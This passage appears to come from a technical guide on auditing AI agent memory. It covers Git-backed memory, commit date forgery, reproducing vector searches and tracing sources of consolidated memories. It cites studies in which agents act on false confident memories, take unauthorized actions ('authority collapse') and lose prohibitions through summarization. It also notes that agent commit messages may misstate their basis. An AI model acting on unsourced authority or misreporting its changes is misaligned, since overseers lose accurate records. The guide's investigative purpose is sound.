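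If the code grouped versions by path instead of by ID, the returns note would appear in both folders on 10 June. If it dropped the deletion rows, which have no content, the expired promotion would reappear. When a memory's newest version is redacted, the code reports that memory as unknown, because falling back to the previous version would produce text that the store no longer held.

Requests that include the full text return at most 20 versions a page, so 3,000 versions take 150 requests. Listing the versions without their text and then fetching only the selected ones is usually quicker. The result is complete only if the service still retains every version needed. A versioned S3 bucket has the same structure, except that S3 identifies a file by its path alone, so a rename looks like one file disappearing and another appearing.

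### Letta's Git-backed memory

Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, gives each agent a Git repository of markdown files. According to Letta's *MemFS*, the software places a working copy of the repository on whatever computer the agent is using. The agent edits the files with ordinary tools, commits the changes, and, if Letta hosts the agent, pushes the commits to Letta's servers. People can also edit the files in Letta's web app, according to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*. The software sets the repository's author name to the agent's, because a commit from the agent's shell would otherwise carry the name of the computer's owner.

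Letta says that every memory edit goes into a commit, but the agent has to make that commit. Until it does, the edit exists only on one machine. If the agent overwrites the text before committing, or the machine fails, the text is lost, even though the agent may already have read it from disk and acted on it. An older edition of Letta's *MemFS* says that the software periodically reminds the agent about uncommitted changes. `letta memory status` lists them and shows whether a push is due.

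Background subagents (helper agents) review past conversations and tidy the memory. Each one works in a Git worktree, a second working directory that belongs to the same repository, and Letta merges its changes into the main memory when it finishes. This complicates as-of queries. A subagent might commit the $50 limit at 14:10 while its work reaches the main memory only at 14:40. At 14:32 the repository contains the new limit, but the main agent's files don't. The query should therefore follow the main branch alone:

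```sh
commit=$(git rev-list -1 --first-parent \
         --before="2026-06-10T14:32:00Z" main)
git show "$commit:customers/4417.md"
```

The `--first-parent` option skips commits that came in through a merge. It fails when the main branch hasn't changed since the subagent started, because Git can then move the main branch forward to the subagent's last commit without creating a merge commit. The 14:10 commit then looks as if it had always been on the main branch. Only the reflog, a temporary local list of where each branch has pointed, records when the branch moved.

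Some Letta agents exist only on one machine, and their users are responsible for backups. The command `letta memory backup` saves a dated copy of the memory directory. The restore command overwrites the current memory, so it's wise to back up again before restoring. Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos* describes a less demanding option, a second remote repository to which the software automatically pushes every commit in the background. A failed push doesn't block the commit and appears only in a log file, so someone should check occasionally that the copy is current.

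### How a file history misleads

One commit can combine several edits. If the limit went from $500 to $200 in the morning and to $50 in the afternoon, a combined commit shows only a change from $500 to $50, which makes a $180 refund at noon hard to explain. Developers often squash, or combine, commits to keep a project's history readable, and Willison (2026) gives a one-line prompt that makes a coding agent squash the last three. A gap between a commit's two dates or changes to many unrelated files may be signs of squashing. If the agent edited several times before committing, the repository contains no sign of it, and the investigator has to count the file writes in the session transcript. Letta's instructions, reproduced in Tessl's *Managing Shared Memory*, tell its agents to make a separate commit for each thing they learn.

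Edits can also come from outside the agent's tools. Claude Code has a built-in undo feature that saves files at each user prompt, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't track changes made by shell commands and normally misses manual edits and edits from other sessions. Git detects these edits but can attribute them to the wrong author. If a colleague fixes the limit in a text editor and the agent then commits everything in the directory, the fix appears under the agent's name. An investigator can detect this by looking for a changed line that no tool call in the transcript wrote. Newer instructions for Letta agents, in skills.sh's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, reduce the risk by having the agent name each file it changed and commit in the same shell call.

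Each Git commit has an author date, meant to show when the change was written, and a committer date, meant to show when the commit was created. The committer can set the first with a command option and the second with an environment variable. Anyone who commits the $50 limit at 16:10 with both dates set to 14:00 makes it look as though the agent had the right limit and ignored it. A commit dated earlier than its parent is suspicious, but a careful forger can avoid this. The investigator then needs evidence from outside the repository, such as the server's record of when the push arrived or a 15:00 file-system snapshot that still contains the $500 limit.

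Dates also change without any bad intent. When two Letta agents push to a shared repository at once, the software rebases the later one's work, recreating its commits on top of the other agent's. Rebasing keeps the author date but resets the committer date, as *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) explains. An agent could write a limit at 14:20, act on it at 14:32 and have its commit rebased at 14:35. The `--before` option uses committer dates, so the query above would miss that limit. *Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) recommends determining the order of commits from their parent links rather than their timestamps.

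Commit messages are the agent's own account of a change. They tend to be long, which can make them look better founded than they are. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found a median of 73 words for Claude Code's messages, against 10 for human ones in the same repositories. A message like "updated limit after contract change" may be accurate, or the model may have inferred the contract change from a customer's complaint. Letta tells its agents to cite the conversation and message IDs behind each memory and never to invent a source, but its pre-commit validation covers only the files' metadata headers, so it doesn't check those citations. An investigator can still use a cited message ID to open and read the original message.

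Software can record the cause of a change more reliably than the model can. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits by GitHub's cloud coding agent list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and link to the session logs. The logs show what the agent read before making the change, which the commit message may leave out.

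### Choosing a method

For one agent on one machine, Git is enough, provided that software makes the commits. The program that runs the agent can execute this after every tool call, filling in the session and turn itself:

```sh
cd "$MEMORY_DIR" && git add -A &&
(git diff --cached --quiet ||
 git commit -q -m "session $SESSION_ID turn $TURN") &&
git push -q
```

`git add -A` stages new and deleted files as well as modified ones. The commit message links to the transcript instead of paraphrasing it. The memory repository should be separate from the project's code, so that nobody squashes the memory history while tidying the code, and it should be pushed to another machine.

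For a hosted fleet, a service that versions every write and ties it to a session is better than relying on hundreds of agents to commit their own changes. Regular exports are also needed if the history has to outlast the service's retention period. Teams that run their own fleet can get a similar record from a versioned bucket, as long as the agents write to it directly, each agent has its own credentials, and the team keeps the access logs. Another option is Strands Agents' *GitHub Storage*, which saves each entry as a file in a GitHub repository without the model having to run Git.

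A store that several agents share needs to record reliably who made each change and prevent lost updates. For short facts such as refund limits, a hosted store with the hash check works well, with read-only access for sessions that only look things up. Git is better for long documents because it can merge edits to different parts of the same file, but it won't detect contradictory limits that two agents write in different files. With Git, each agent also reads from its own working copy, which may be hours behind the shared repository, so the software should log which commit each agent had on disk when it acted.

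## Keeping versions of vector indexes

Besides the text of the memories, the results of a semantic search depend on the embeddings, the index, the settings and the wording of the query. Any of these can change while the text stays the same, so saving the text of every memory is not enough to repeat an old search.

### From text to search result

When an agent saves a memory, software splits the text into passages if it is long. An embedding model, usually separate from the agent's own model, then computes an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 1,536 of them. The database stores each embedding beside its passage and adds the embedding to the index.

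To search, the agent writes a query such as "refund limit for customer 4417", and the same embedding model converts it into numbers. The database then measures how close the query is to the stored memories. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|)

Here *q* is the query's embedding, *v* is a memory's embedding, *q* · *v* is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |*q*| and |*v*| are their lengths. A higher value means a closer match. The database may apply filters, for example to keep only this customer's memories, and returns the best few. Some applications then run a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each text and reorders the results. The texts that remain go into the agent's prompt.

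Exact search compares the query with every stored embedding. Large stores often use approximate search instead, which is faster but can miss a close match. The best-known method is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to some of its near neighbors in a graph. A search enters the graph at one point, keeps moving to linked embeddings that are closer to the query, and stops when it finds none closer. pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, searches exactly unless the user creates an approximate index, which changes the results, according to its documentation.

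### What a repeat search needs

| Keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| Texts, and the rules for splitting them | A different split gives different passages to match |
| Embeddings | They determine every distance |
| Embedding model, version and numeric precision | A new query needs the same model as the stored memories |
| Index type, build settings, software version and order of writes | They shape an approximate index |
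| Distance measure, number of results and other search settings | A wider search can find memories that a narrow one misses |
| Filters | They exclude memories however close the match |
| Query text and its embedding | The agent may word the query differently next time |
| Reranker and its version | It can change the final order and selection |

Of the things needed to repeat a search, teams most often neglect to save the query. A customer asks for money back, but the agent's model may search the index for "refund limit", "damaged goods policy" or something else. If the query wasn't saved, an investigator has to guess its wording, and so runs a new search instead of repeating the original.

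For memories that may matter in an investigation, it's safer to keep the embeddings than to recompute them from the text later. Recomputing is feasible if the team has the model's files and can recreate the setup. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) ran three embedding models in eight configurations each, five times per configuration, and every configuration produced identical embeddings on every run. But changing the numeric precision shifted the embeddings slightly, and a team that uses a hosted model can't recompute them once the provider withdraws the model.

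### Why restored rows can return different results

An HNSW index rebuilt from exactly restored texts and embeddings can return different memories from the original index, because the links in its graph depend on the embeddings' insertion order. The original may have grown one memory at a time over months, while a rebuild may read the rows in order of their IDs.

*The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that insertion order matters in practice, especially when the content of data is correlated with when it arrives. This is often true of agent memory. For example, a product recall produces a week of memories about one product.

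Deletions also make a rebuilt index differ from the original. Many HNSW implementations mark a deleted embedding but leave it in the graph for a while, so that searches can still pass through it to reach its neighbors. An index rebuilt from the surviving rows lacks that node, so searches take different paths.

HNSW can be deterministic. When Wang and Tallent built each type of index five times from the same embeddings, with fixed random seeds, all five builds gave identical results. A team could in principle reproduce an old index by replaying its event log in the original order through the same software version. The team would also have to repeat any cleanup of deleted entries at the right points, which few logs record.

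In another experiment, they searched an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more, and repeated the same 100 queries. HNSW kept 79% of its original top 50, and two other approximate methods kept about 80%. This drop is not much evidence against HNSW, because the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection. If they were as relevant as the old ones, an exact search would also have given them about a fifth of the top 50 places. The documents that stayed in the results kept their relative order, which fits this explanation. An investigator therefore can't rely on today's index to show what an old search returned, even if nobody has edited or deleted anything.

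Switching to a new embedding model changes search results far more. Wang and Tallent gave three models the same 5,000 documents and used exact search, so only the embeddings differed. Each pair of models shared, on average, only 43–54% of their top 50 results.

Mixing embedding models is even worse. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, and the old model embedded the $500 memory as (0.8, 0.6) and a note about delivery as (0.6, 0.8). If the old model also embeds the query, as (1, 0), the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the $500 memory comes first. If a new model embeds the same query as (0, 1), the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, and the delivery note comes first. The database reports no error, because both models produce embeddings of the same length.

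A database upgrade could unintentionally change whether the same SQL query runs an exact or an approximate search. According to PostgreSQL's announcement of pgvector 0.8.0, that release changed how the database estimates when to use an approximate index, and it may now use an ordinary index that allows an exact search.

The practical remedy is to run exact searches over the saved embeddings, since insertion order doesn't affect the results. Exact search is fast enough for the handful of searches an investigator needs. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) reports that a 64-thread server completed ten exact searches a second over 8.8 million text passages, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. An agent with 10,000 memories can also use exact search for its live queries, which avoids the problem altogether.

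If the live index was approximate, an exact search shows which memories were closest to the query but not which ones the agent received. An HNSW search may have missed the $500 memory that the exact search lists first, and only a log of the results returned at the time can show whether it did. pgvector's documentation recommends comparing approximate with exact results to monitor accuracy, and a team that does so regularly will at least know how often they differ.

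### As-of searches in four vector databases

Full snapshots, tables with built-in versions, and time-stamped rows all preserve past contents, but they differ in how much work an investigator has to do before searching.

LanceDB, an open-source vector database, creates a new version of a table with every change. An investigator can check out an old version, which gives a read-only view, and search it without restoring anything:

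```python
past = [v for v in table.list_versions() if v["timestamp"] <= t]
table.checkout(max(v["version"] for v in past))
results = table.search(saved_query_embedding).limit(5).to_list()
table.checkout_latest()
```

As in Claude's memory stores, a rollback creates a new version, so the version in effect at a given moment is the newest one created before it. Version numbers alone are a poor measure of how often the agent wrote, because index updates and compaction (rewriting files to save space) also create versions.

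LanceDB's maintenance command, `optimize()`, can delete old versions, by default those more than seven days old. An investigator who arrives in July would then find no version from 10 June. The command keeps tagged versions for as long as the tag exists, so a team can have software tag a version each day, or whenever the agent takes a consequential action.

Qdrant, another vector database, has snapshots but no built-in way to query the past. Qdrant's *Snapshots* describes each one as an archive of a single collection on a single node, with its configuration, embeddings and attached data. A cluster with several nodes needs a snapshot from each. The investigator has to restore them to a cluster running the same minor version of Qdrant, so it's wise to archive the software along with the data. By default, Qdrant gives existing data priority over the snapshot, so restoring to a new collection,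 which has no data, leaves it empty. Setting the priority to `snapshot` prevents this.

Qdrant's collection snapshots also leave out aliases, the names that applications use to refer to a collection. After re-embedding an agent's memories, a team may switch an alias from the old collection to the new one. Snapshots of the two collections don't show which one the agent was searching, so the team has to log the switch separately.

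Milvus, an open-source database developed mainly by Zilliz, once had a feature called Time Travel that let users specify a past timestamp in a search. Milvus (2023) deprecated it in version 2.3.0, citing its inactivity and the difficulties it caused for the system's architecture. Older tutorials may still recommend it. *Zilliz Announces Milvus 3.0* (Feng, 2026) describes snapshots, a partial replacement that provides read-only views of a collection at one moment.

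On the company's cloud service, the investigator first restores such a snapshot to a new collection. Zilliz's *Manage Snapshots (SDK)* says that this copies the index files instead of rebuilding the index, which avoids the problem of insertion order. The snapshot may lack the latest writes because it contains only data that the database has already flushed to storage, so Zilliz recommends pausing writes and flushing before taking one. Another Zilliz page, *Snapshot をデータソースとして使用* ("using a snapshot as a data source"), explains how to define an external collection over the snapshot. Milvus builds its own indexes for external collections, so an approximate search there may not match the original.

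pgvector has no as-of search of its own, but PostgreSQL offers two ways to get one. Point-in-time recovery starts from a backup and replays the database's log of changes up to a chosen moment, on a separate server. pgvector writes to the same log, so recovery covers the embeddings and their indexes as well. The other way is to give each row start and end times, as in the refund table, and search the past directly.

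| System | As-of search | Moments covered | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanceDB | Direct, by checking out a version | Every change, until cleanup | Default cleanup after seven days |
| Qdrant | After restoring | When someone took a snapshot | Default priority can produce an empty collection |
| Milvus on Zilliz Cloud | After restoring | When someone took a snapshot | Missing unflushed writes |
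| pgvector with recovery | After restoring | Any moment the backups and log cover | A gap in the saved log |
| pgvector with time-stamped rows | Direct | Every change | Filtering after the index search |

Time-stamped rows work in any vector database that can filter by date. Milvus, for example, has a time-zone-aware timestamp field that stores every time in UTC. Time-stamped rows are usually the best choice if an investigator will need to see what was stored at many points in time, because one table holds the records for all of them. Restoring the original index is better for investigating how it behaved.

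### Filtering by date before ranking

With time-stamped rows, an as-of search has to remove the memories that the store didn't hold at the chosen moment. The stage at which it does so can change the answer. Suppose an investigator repeats the agent's refund query for 14:32 on 10 June, and the table now ranks these memories closest:

| Rank | Memory | Stored from | Stored until | Held at 14:32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
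| 1 | Limit is $50 | 10 June, 16:10 | no end | No |
| 2 | Limit is $500 | 1 June | 10 June, 16:10 | Yes |
| 3 | Agent refunded $480 | 10 June, 14:33 | no end | No |
| 4 | Refund to the original card | 20 May | no end | Yes |
| 5 | Ask a manager about large refunds | 2 July | no end | No |
| 6 | Customer reported a broken lamp | 10 June, 14:20 | no end | Yes |
| 7 | Ask for photos of damage | 2 June | no end | Yes |
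| 8 | Accept returns for 30 days | 15 April | no end | Yes |

If the software takes the top five and then filters by date, only ranks 2 and 4 remain. If it filters first, it returns ranks 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, the five closest memories that the store held at the time. The shorter list omits the broken lamp, and the lamp may be why the agent paid. The shorter list could also lead the investigator to think that the agent had little information.

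With an approximate index, pgvector applies a query's date condition after scanning the index, even though the condition comes before the ranking in the SQL. By default, an HNSW scan collects 40 candidates. If a condition matches 10% of the rows, about four candidates remain, according to pgvector's documentation.

A history table reaches that point quickly. If a store holds 10,000 current memories and replaces 200 a day, the table has 83,000 rows after a year, and about 12% of them were current at any given moment. A search for ten memories from one moment would return about five.

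Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep scanning until it has enough matches, up to a limit of about 20,000 rows by default. For an investigation, it's simpler to turn off the index scan and search exactly:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL enable_indexscan = off;
SELECT text
FROM   memory
WHERE  tx_from <= TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
  AND  tx_to   >  TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
ORDER BY embedding <=> :saved_query_embedding
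LIMIT  5;
COMMIT;
```

`<=>` means cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. If the store records commit numbers, the query should use them instead of the timestamps.

### What old embeddings cost to store

At 4 bytes a number, an embedding of 1,536 numbers takes up 6,144 bytes, so one million embeddings take up about 6.1 GB, excluding the texts and the index. Thirty full daily copies would take up about 184 GB. Time-stamped rows add only new embeddings, so 200 changes a day add about 1.2 MB.

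Snapshots that share files with the live collection are also small, but they work only as long as those files exist. Zilliz's snapshots store only metadata and lists of files. The company recommends them for days or weeks, and separate backups for longer periods.

Re-embedding adds the most storage because it changes every number, so the old and new embeddings have no data in common. A new model with embeddings of the same length adds 6.1 GB, for a total of 12.3 GB, and one with embeddings twice as long adds 12.3 GB by itself. The team doesn't need to re-embed memories that are no longer current, since repeating an old search requires the old embeddings. pgvector's documentation shows a table that holds embeddings from several models, with a separate index for each.

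Storing each number in 2 bytes halves the storage needed, with little effect on search results. In the tests of Vectorium and kANNolo, exact search over embeddings stored this way found 99.94% of the true top ten among the 8.8 million passages. A team that wants this saving should use the smaller embeddings in the live index too, so that the archive contains the same numbers the agent's searches used.

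### Whether old memories harm the agent

Keeping superseded memories can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated agent that had to choose a tool for each task and kept a memory of which tool had worked before. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and in one phase the experimenters secretly reversed which tool was correct. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, using fixed programs instead of a language model so that only the memory method varied.

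| Memory method | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

TEPA gives each memory a key identifying its subject and counts the outcomes that support or contradict the memory. After enough contradictions, it moves the memory to an archive that normal searches don't cover. Its score of 0.950 means it failed two of 40 tasks, and most of its failures came right after the reversal, before enough contradictions had built up. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the archiving step, success fell to 0.211. A version of the experiment with real files and tools gave nearly the same results.

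In this experiment, "last write wins" scored poorly because it saved only successful attempts, which left the outdated memory in place until the agent happened to succeed with another tool. Replacing old values can still be useful. On a benchmark that states each new fact outright, with a language model answering the questions, last write wins and TEPA both scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for append-only memory.

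The objection is sound, but it applies to what the agent's searches return, not to what the store keeps. TEPA keeps every revoked memory for audit, just as Li and Li's system keeps the facts it hides. Software can also be wrong about which memories are outdated, and a team can restore a memory that was hidden by mistake but not one that was deleted. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate fell to 0.777. In a small test with very long histories, TEPA scored 0.000, while append-only memory scored 0.350.

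In pgvector, a partial index, which covers only the rows that meet a condition, keeps history out of live search:

```sql
CREATE INDEX ON memory USING hnsw (embedding vector_cosine_ops)
WHERE tx_to = TIMESTAMP '9999-12-31 00:00:00';
```

The agent's queries must include the same condition. Without it, PostgreSQL searches the whole table, and the old $500 limit can reappear in the agent's prompt. It is safest to create a database view that contains only current rows and let the agent's account read the view but not the table behind it.

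## Keeping the sources of merged and summarized memories

Restoring an old memory shows an investigator what text the agent had, but not what that text was based on. This matters most after consolidation, because the merged text can depend on several sources without matching any of them.

### How a model consolidates memories

Mem0's original design shows the usual steps. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe an extraction phase followed by an update phase. During extraction, a language model receives the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and lists the statements worth keeping. For each statement, the software then finds the ten most similar stored memories and asks the model to pick an operation:

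| Operation | When the model should choose it | Effect on the store |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | No stored memory has the same meaning | A new memory appears |
| UPDATE | The statement adds to a stored memory | New text replaces the old |
| DELETE | The statement contradicts a stored memory | The old memory disappears |
| NOOP | The store needs no change | None |

Even NOOP can lose evidence. If a second source confirms a stored refund limit, the model may leave the store unchanged, with no record that the limit had two sources. The model also receives only the ten top-ranked memories, so a contradictory memory ranked eleventh stays in the store.

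Mem0 replaced this design with its add-only algorithm in April 2026. According to *Platform*, Mem0's guide to the change, the new algorithm doesn't reprocess existing memories, so an older store may still contain merged texts. It also gives the agent's statements the same weight as the user's. A memory such as "refund limit confirmed at $500" may therefore come from the agent, so even a store that never merges memories needs to record who made each statement.

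### Three notes and one sentence

Suppose the $500 sentence in the refund example came from three notes:

| Date | Source | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | The customer, in a chat | "I think I can get up to $500 back" |
| 30 May | A support colleague, by email | "Probably $500, like most accounts on that plan" |
| 1 June | A page of a contract | "Refunds of up to $500 for damaged goods" |

On 1 June, a consolidation job replaces the notes with "this customer may be refunded up to $500". The new memory omits the doubt in the first two notes and the condition in the third.

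The new memory's history contains one version, created on 1 June. If the store also keeps a record of deletions, the investigator can see that the three notes were deleted that day. But the same job may have deleted 40 memories and written 12 without recording which old memories went into which new ones. If the contract page later turns out to belong to another customer, the investigator can't tell from the version history whether the $500 sentence depended on it.

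Removing doubt from a memory can change what an agent does. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave an access-control agent a memory that wrongly described a user, Alice, as an administrator. All five models tested wrongly granted 81% of requests when the memory was worded as fact, and between 0% and 40% when it was worded as "probably" true. Naming a user as the source of the claim worded as fact made a clear difference to only one model.

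Kwon also found that two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned each of five casual remarks about Alice into a confident fact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the remarks contained a word like "probably". In a test that did use such words, Zep created no flat facts from "probably" for any of 12 people, but created them from "rumor has it" for 11 of the 12. It also kept the original message. Telling the extraction model to preserve expressions of doubt cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, but the agent still acted on statements that were confident to begin with.

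A merged memory can also lose the limits on what its source could authorize, a failure that *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls authority collapse. For example, a customer's belief about a refund limit is a reason for the agent to look up the limit, but it doesn't authorize the agent to pay a refund. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this failure occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, and that storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The label specifies what the agent may do with a claim, which may be why it worked better than naming only the speaker did in Kwon's test.

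### What repeated summarization loses

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters and then asked it for individual facts. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly, replied that it lacked the information for the other 60%, and invented nothing. The summary probably lost more than 60% of the facts, because keeping 40% would have left fewer than four characters for each. The questions therefore probably favored facts it had kept.

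In one experiment, researchers put 20 unusual project rules, such as a retry limit of seven instead of three, into an 88-turn conversation and summarized it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round of summarization, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model continued with apparent confidence and broke the rules that had been lost.

Summaries seem especially likely to lose prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which software had summarized the conversation to save space. The summaries kept about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had set beforehand. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it was building by reading its own code, but it can't recover a prohibition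 that way. Investigators often need to know whether an agent had been told not to do something, and summaries are an unreliable record of that.

Results vary widely with the test. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average on a test suite called ConPACT, while a separate pass that extracted and pinned the constraints preserved most of them. In a test of repeated summarization in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the ten facts tested. The other two came after the agent ran a search that accidentally brought the facts back into its context, and the next summary lost them again.

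Repeatedly rewriting memories can make them less useful even when every source is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it could already solve without memory, and had it write down lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it consolidated all the solutions at once, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated its memory after each puzzle.

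The puzzles measure problem-solving rather than recall of facts. Still, both memories came from the same material, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the difference. Newer models did only somewhat better. When GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models managed their own memory, accuracy rose at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from its peak by step 400.

It's therefore safer to write each summary from the original notes than from the previous summary, which is possible only if the originals still exist. Software can also search the originals directly. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) compared this with repeated summarization on twelve facts, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Recall was between 0.33 and 0.56 when each summary overwrote the last, and about 0.95 when the software archived and searched the original text.

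### Google's record of what went into a merge

Memory Bank keeps some of this evidence by default. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, each change to a memory creates an immutable revision containing the resulting text. If a model generated the change from a source such as a conversation, the revision also contains `extracted_memories`, the statements that the model took from the source before merging them. The application can add a label that identifies the source:

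```python
client.memory_banks.memories.generate(
    ...,
    config={"revision_labels": {"data_source": "contract-77"}}
)
```

If the application submits the three notes one at a time, the revisions might look like this:

| `data_source` | Extracted statement | Merged memory |
|---|---|---|
| chat-8812 | Customer thinks refunds go up to $500 | Customer thinks refunds go up to $500 |
| email-310 | Colleague says the limit is probably $500 | Refund limit is probably $500 |
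| contract-77 | Refunds of up to $500 for damaged goods | Customer may be refunded up to $500 |

The investigator can now see that "probably" disappeared when the contract page arrived, which is reasonable. The same step also removed the condition about damaged goods, a mistake the investigator can detect only from the extracted statement.

The extracted statement is a model's paraphrase, so it may have left out a condition or an expression of doubt before the merge began. If the application sends a month of messages in one request, the request's label doesn't narrow the search much. A direct write has no extracted statement. Developers can also switch revisions off for the whole service or a single request, so a gap in the revisions doesn't prove that the memory stayed the same.

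Finding everything a bad source affected takes more work. The documented filter searches one memory's revisions for a label, so the investigator has to run it on every memory. If consolidation deleted a memory, its history ends with an empty revision and remains available for only 48 hours. Applications should therefore save the response to each generation request, which lists the changed memories and the previous revision of each one the service updated or deleted.

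Rolling back may remove too much. If the colleague's email proves wrong, restoring the revision from before the email was merged also discards what the contract page added later. It's better to merge the remaining statements again, ideally from the original sources.

### What Anthropic's dreams preserve

A dream, Anthropic's consolidation job, leaves its input store intact and writes a new one. The service records the IDs of the input store, the sessions and the output store, along with the model, the developer's instructions and the start and end times. It also archives the transcript of the consolidation session, which shows what the model read and wrote. If a dream fails or someone cancels it, a partly written store remains, so an investigator should check the dream's status before treating its output as complete.

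This record links stores, not individual memories, so to find the source of one sentence, the investigator has to search the transcript or compare the sentence with the old files. The record also doesn't specify which versions of those files the dream read. Agents may have changed the input store since the dream began, so the investigator should rebuild it as it stood then.

If someone deletes the old store after switching to the new one, the $500 sentence survives, but the three notes and the record of who wrote them don't. The transcript may contain the notes' text if the model opened them and nobody has deleted the transcript, but it won't contain earlier versions that the model never read. Developers can also delete the original sessions, which would remove the last independent source for many memories. Archiving the old store instead of deleting it avoids most of these losses.

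### What a consolidation record should contain

Neither service's record links each merged sentence to the exact versions behind it. A team that writes its own consolidation software can have it save a record like this one for every job:

```json
{
  "job_id": "cons-0601-17",
  "started_at": "2026-06-01T09:00:04Z",
  "commit": 7902,
  "trigger": "daily cleanup",
  "model": "provider, model name and dated release",
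  "prompt_id": "merge-facts-v12",
  "compared": ["m71:v1", "m74:v2", "m80:v1", "m33:v4"],
  "outputs": [
    {
      "version": "m90:v1",
      "operation": "merge",
      "sources": ["m71:v1", "m74:v2", "m80:v1"],
      "stated_reason": "All three give the same limit"
    }
  ],
  "deleted": ["m71:v1", "m74:v2", "m80:v1"]
}
```

The IDs refer to versions because a memory's text may change after the job. `compared` lists every version given to the model, including `m33:v4`, which it didn't change. If a contradictory memory is missing from that list, the search that selected the candidates missed it, and a better merging prompt wouldn't have helped. `prompt_id` has to point to a saved copy of the full prompt. The software supplies `trigger`, while `stated_reason` is the model's own explanation and may be wrong.

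The software should commit the record in the same transaction as the new memories, so that a crash can't leave one without the other. When the model makes no changes, the software should still write a record, adding the new source to the memory that the source confirms. It must also keep the versions listed in the record, along with the messages or documents they came from.

The model has to fill in `sources`, since only it can match each sentence to its inputs. Software can reject an ID that isn't in `compared`, but it can't tell whether the cited note supports the sentence. A second model can check that. *TRUSTMEM*, a 2026 paper on training models to consolidate memory, uses a judge model that receives the earlier memory, the new input and the operations, and looks for omissions, corruptions and hallucinations. With the consolidation record and the saved texts, a team could run the same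 kind of check months after a merge.

### When a source proves false

If the contract page belongs to another customer, someone has to find everything that depended on it. The source links lead from the page to the $500 sentence, and from there to anything based on that sentence, such as a pending refund. Some of those memories may have other support, so it would be a mistake to mark them all false.

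*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a review for 3 p.m. on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The flight contradicts the memory that the user is free but not the memory of the planned review, so an ordinary memory store may keep the plan.

Their system, StateGraph, looks for pairs of memories in which one might depend on the other. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all the other evidence stayed the same. If not, the dependency is strict. If the first memory contributes support but the second doesn't fall without it, the dependency is weak. When a memory fails, StateGraph follows the links:

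| Dependency | Independent support remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Mark the memory as stale or needing recomputation, then check what depends on it |
| Strict | Yes | Keep the memory |
| Weak | No | Mark the memory as uncertain |
| Weak | Yes | Keep the memory |

In the refund example, the customer's belief and the colleague's guess aren't enough to support the limit without the contract page, so the $500 sentence becomes stale. A pending $480 refund goes back to the agent for replanning. A note about the customer's broken lamp is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the limit.

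Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases that they wrote themselves, 40 of which involved such knock-on effects. Their main measure, Impact-F1, is higher when a system marks the memories that lost their support and lower when it marks others. StateGraph scored 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for their reimplementation of CUPMem, which also searches for knock-on effects, and 49.8% for Mem0. On chains of three or more steps, StateGraph scored 75.1% and CUPMem 49.1%. When the researchers changed StateGraph to mark as stale every memory it reached, its overall score fell to 62.8%.

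This is early evidence from a small set of cases and one language model, with no significance tests. The same model proposes and verifies the links, so it may miss its own mistakes.

StateGraph's biggest weakness is finding the links. Its initial search proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies, and its final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%. A consolidation record avoids much of this problem by saving the links when memories are merged, but someone still has to decide which links are strict.

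Any change of status should create a new version. The $500 sentence may be stale in July, but the investigator needs to know that the store presented it as current on 10 June.

### When a search changes the memory

In some systems, reading memory also changes it. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes REALM, which stores memories as a graph. After each search, a language model selects which links between the recalled memories to add, strengthen or weaken. This step does not change the text of the memories.

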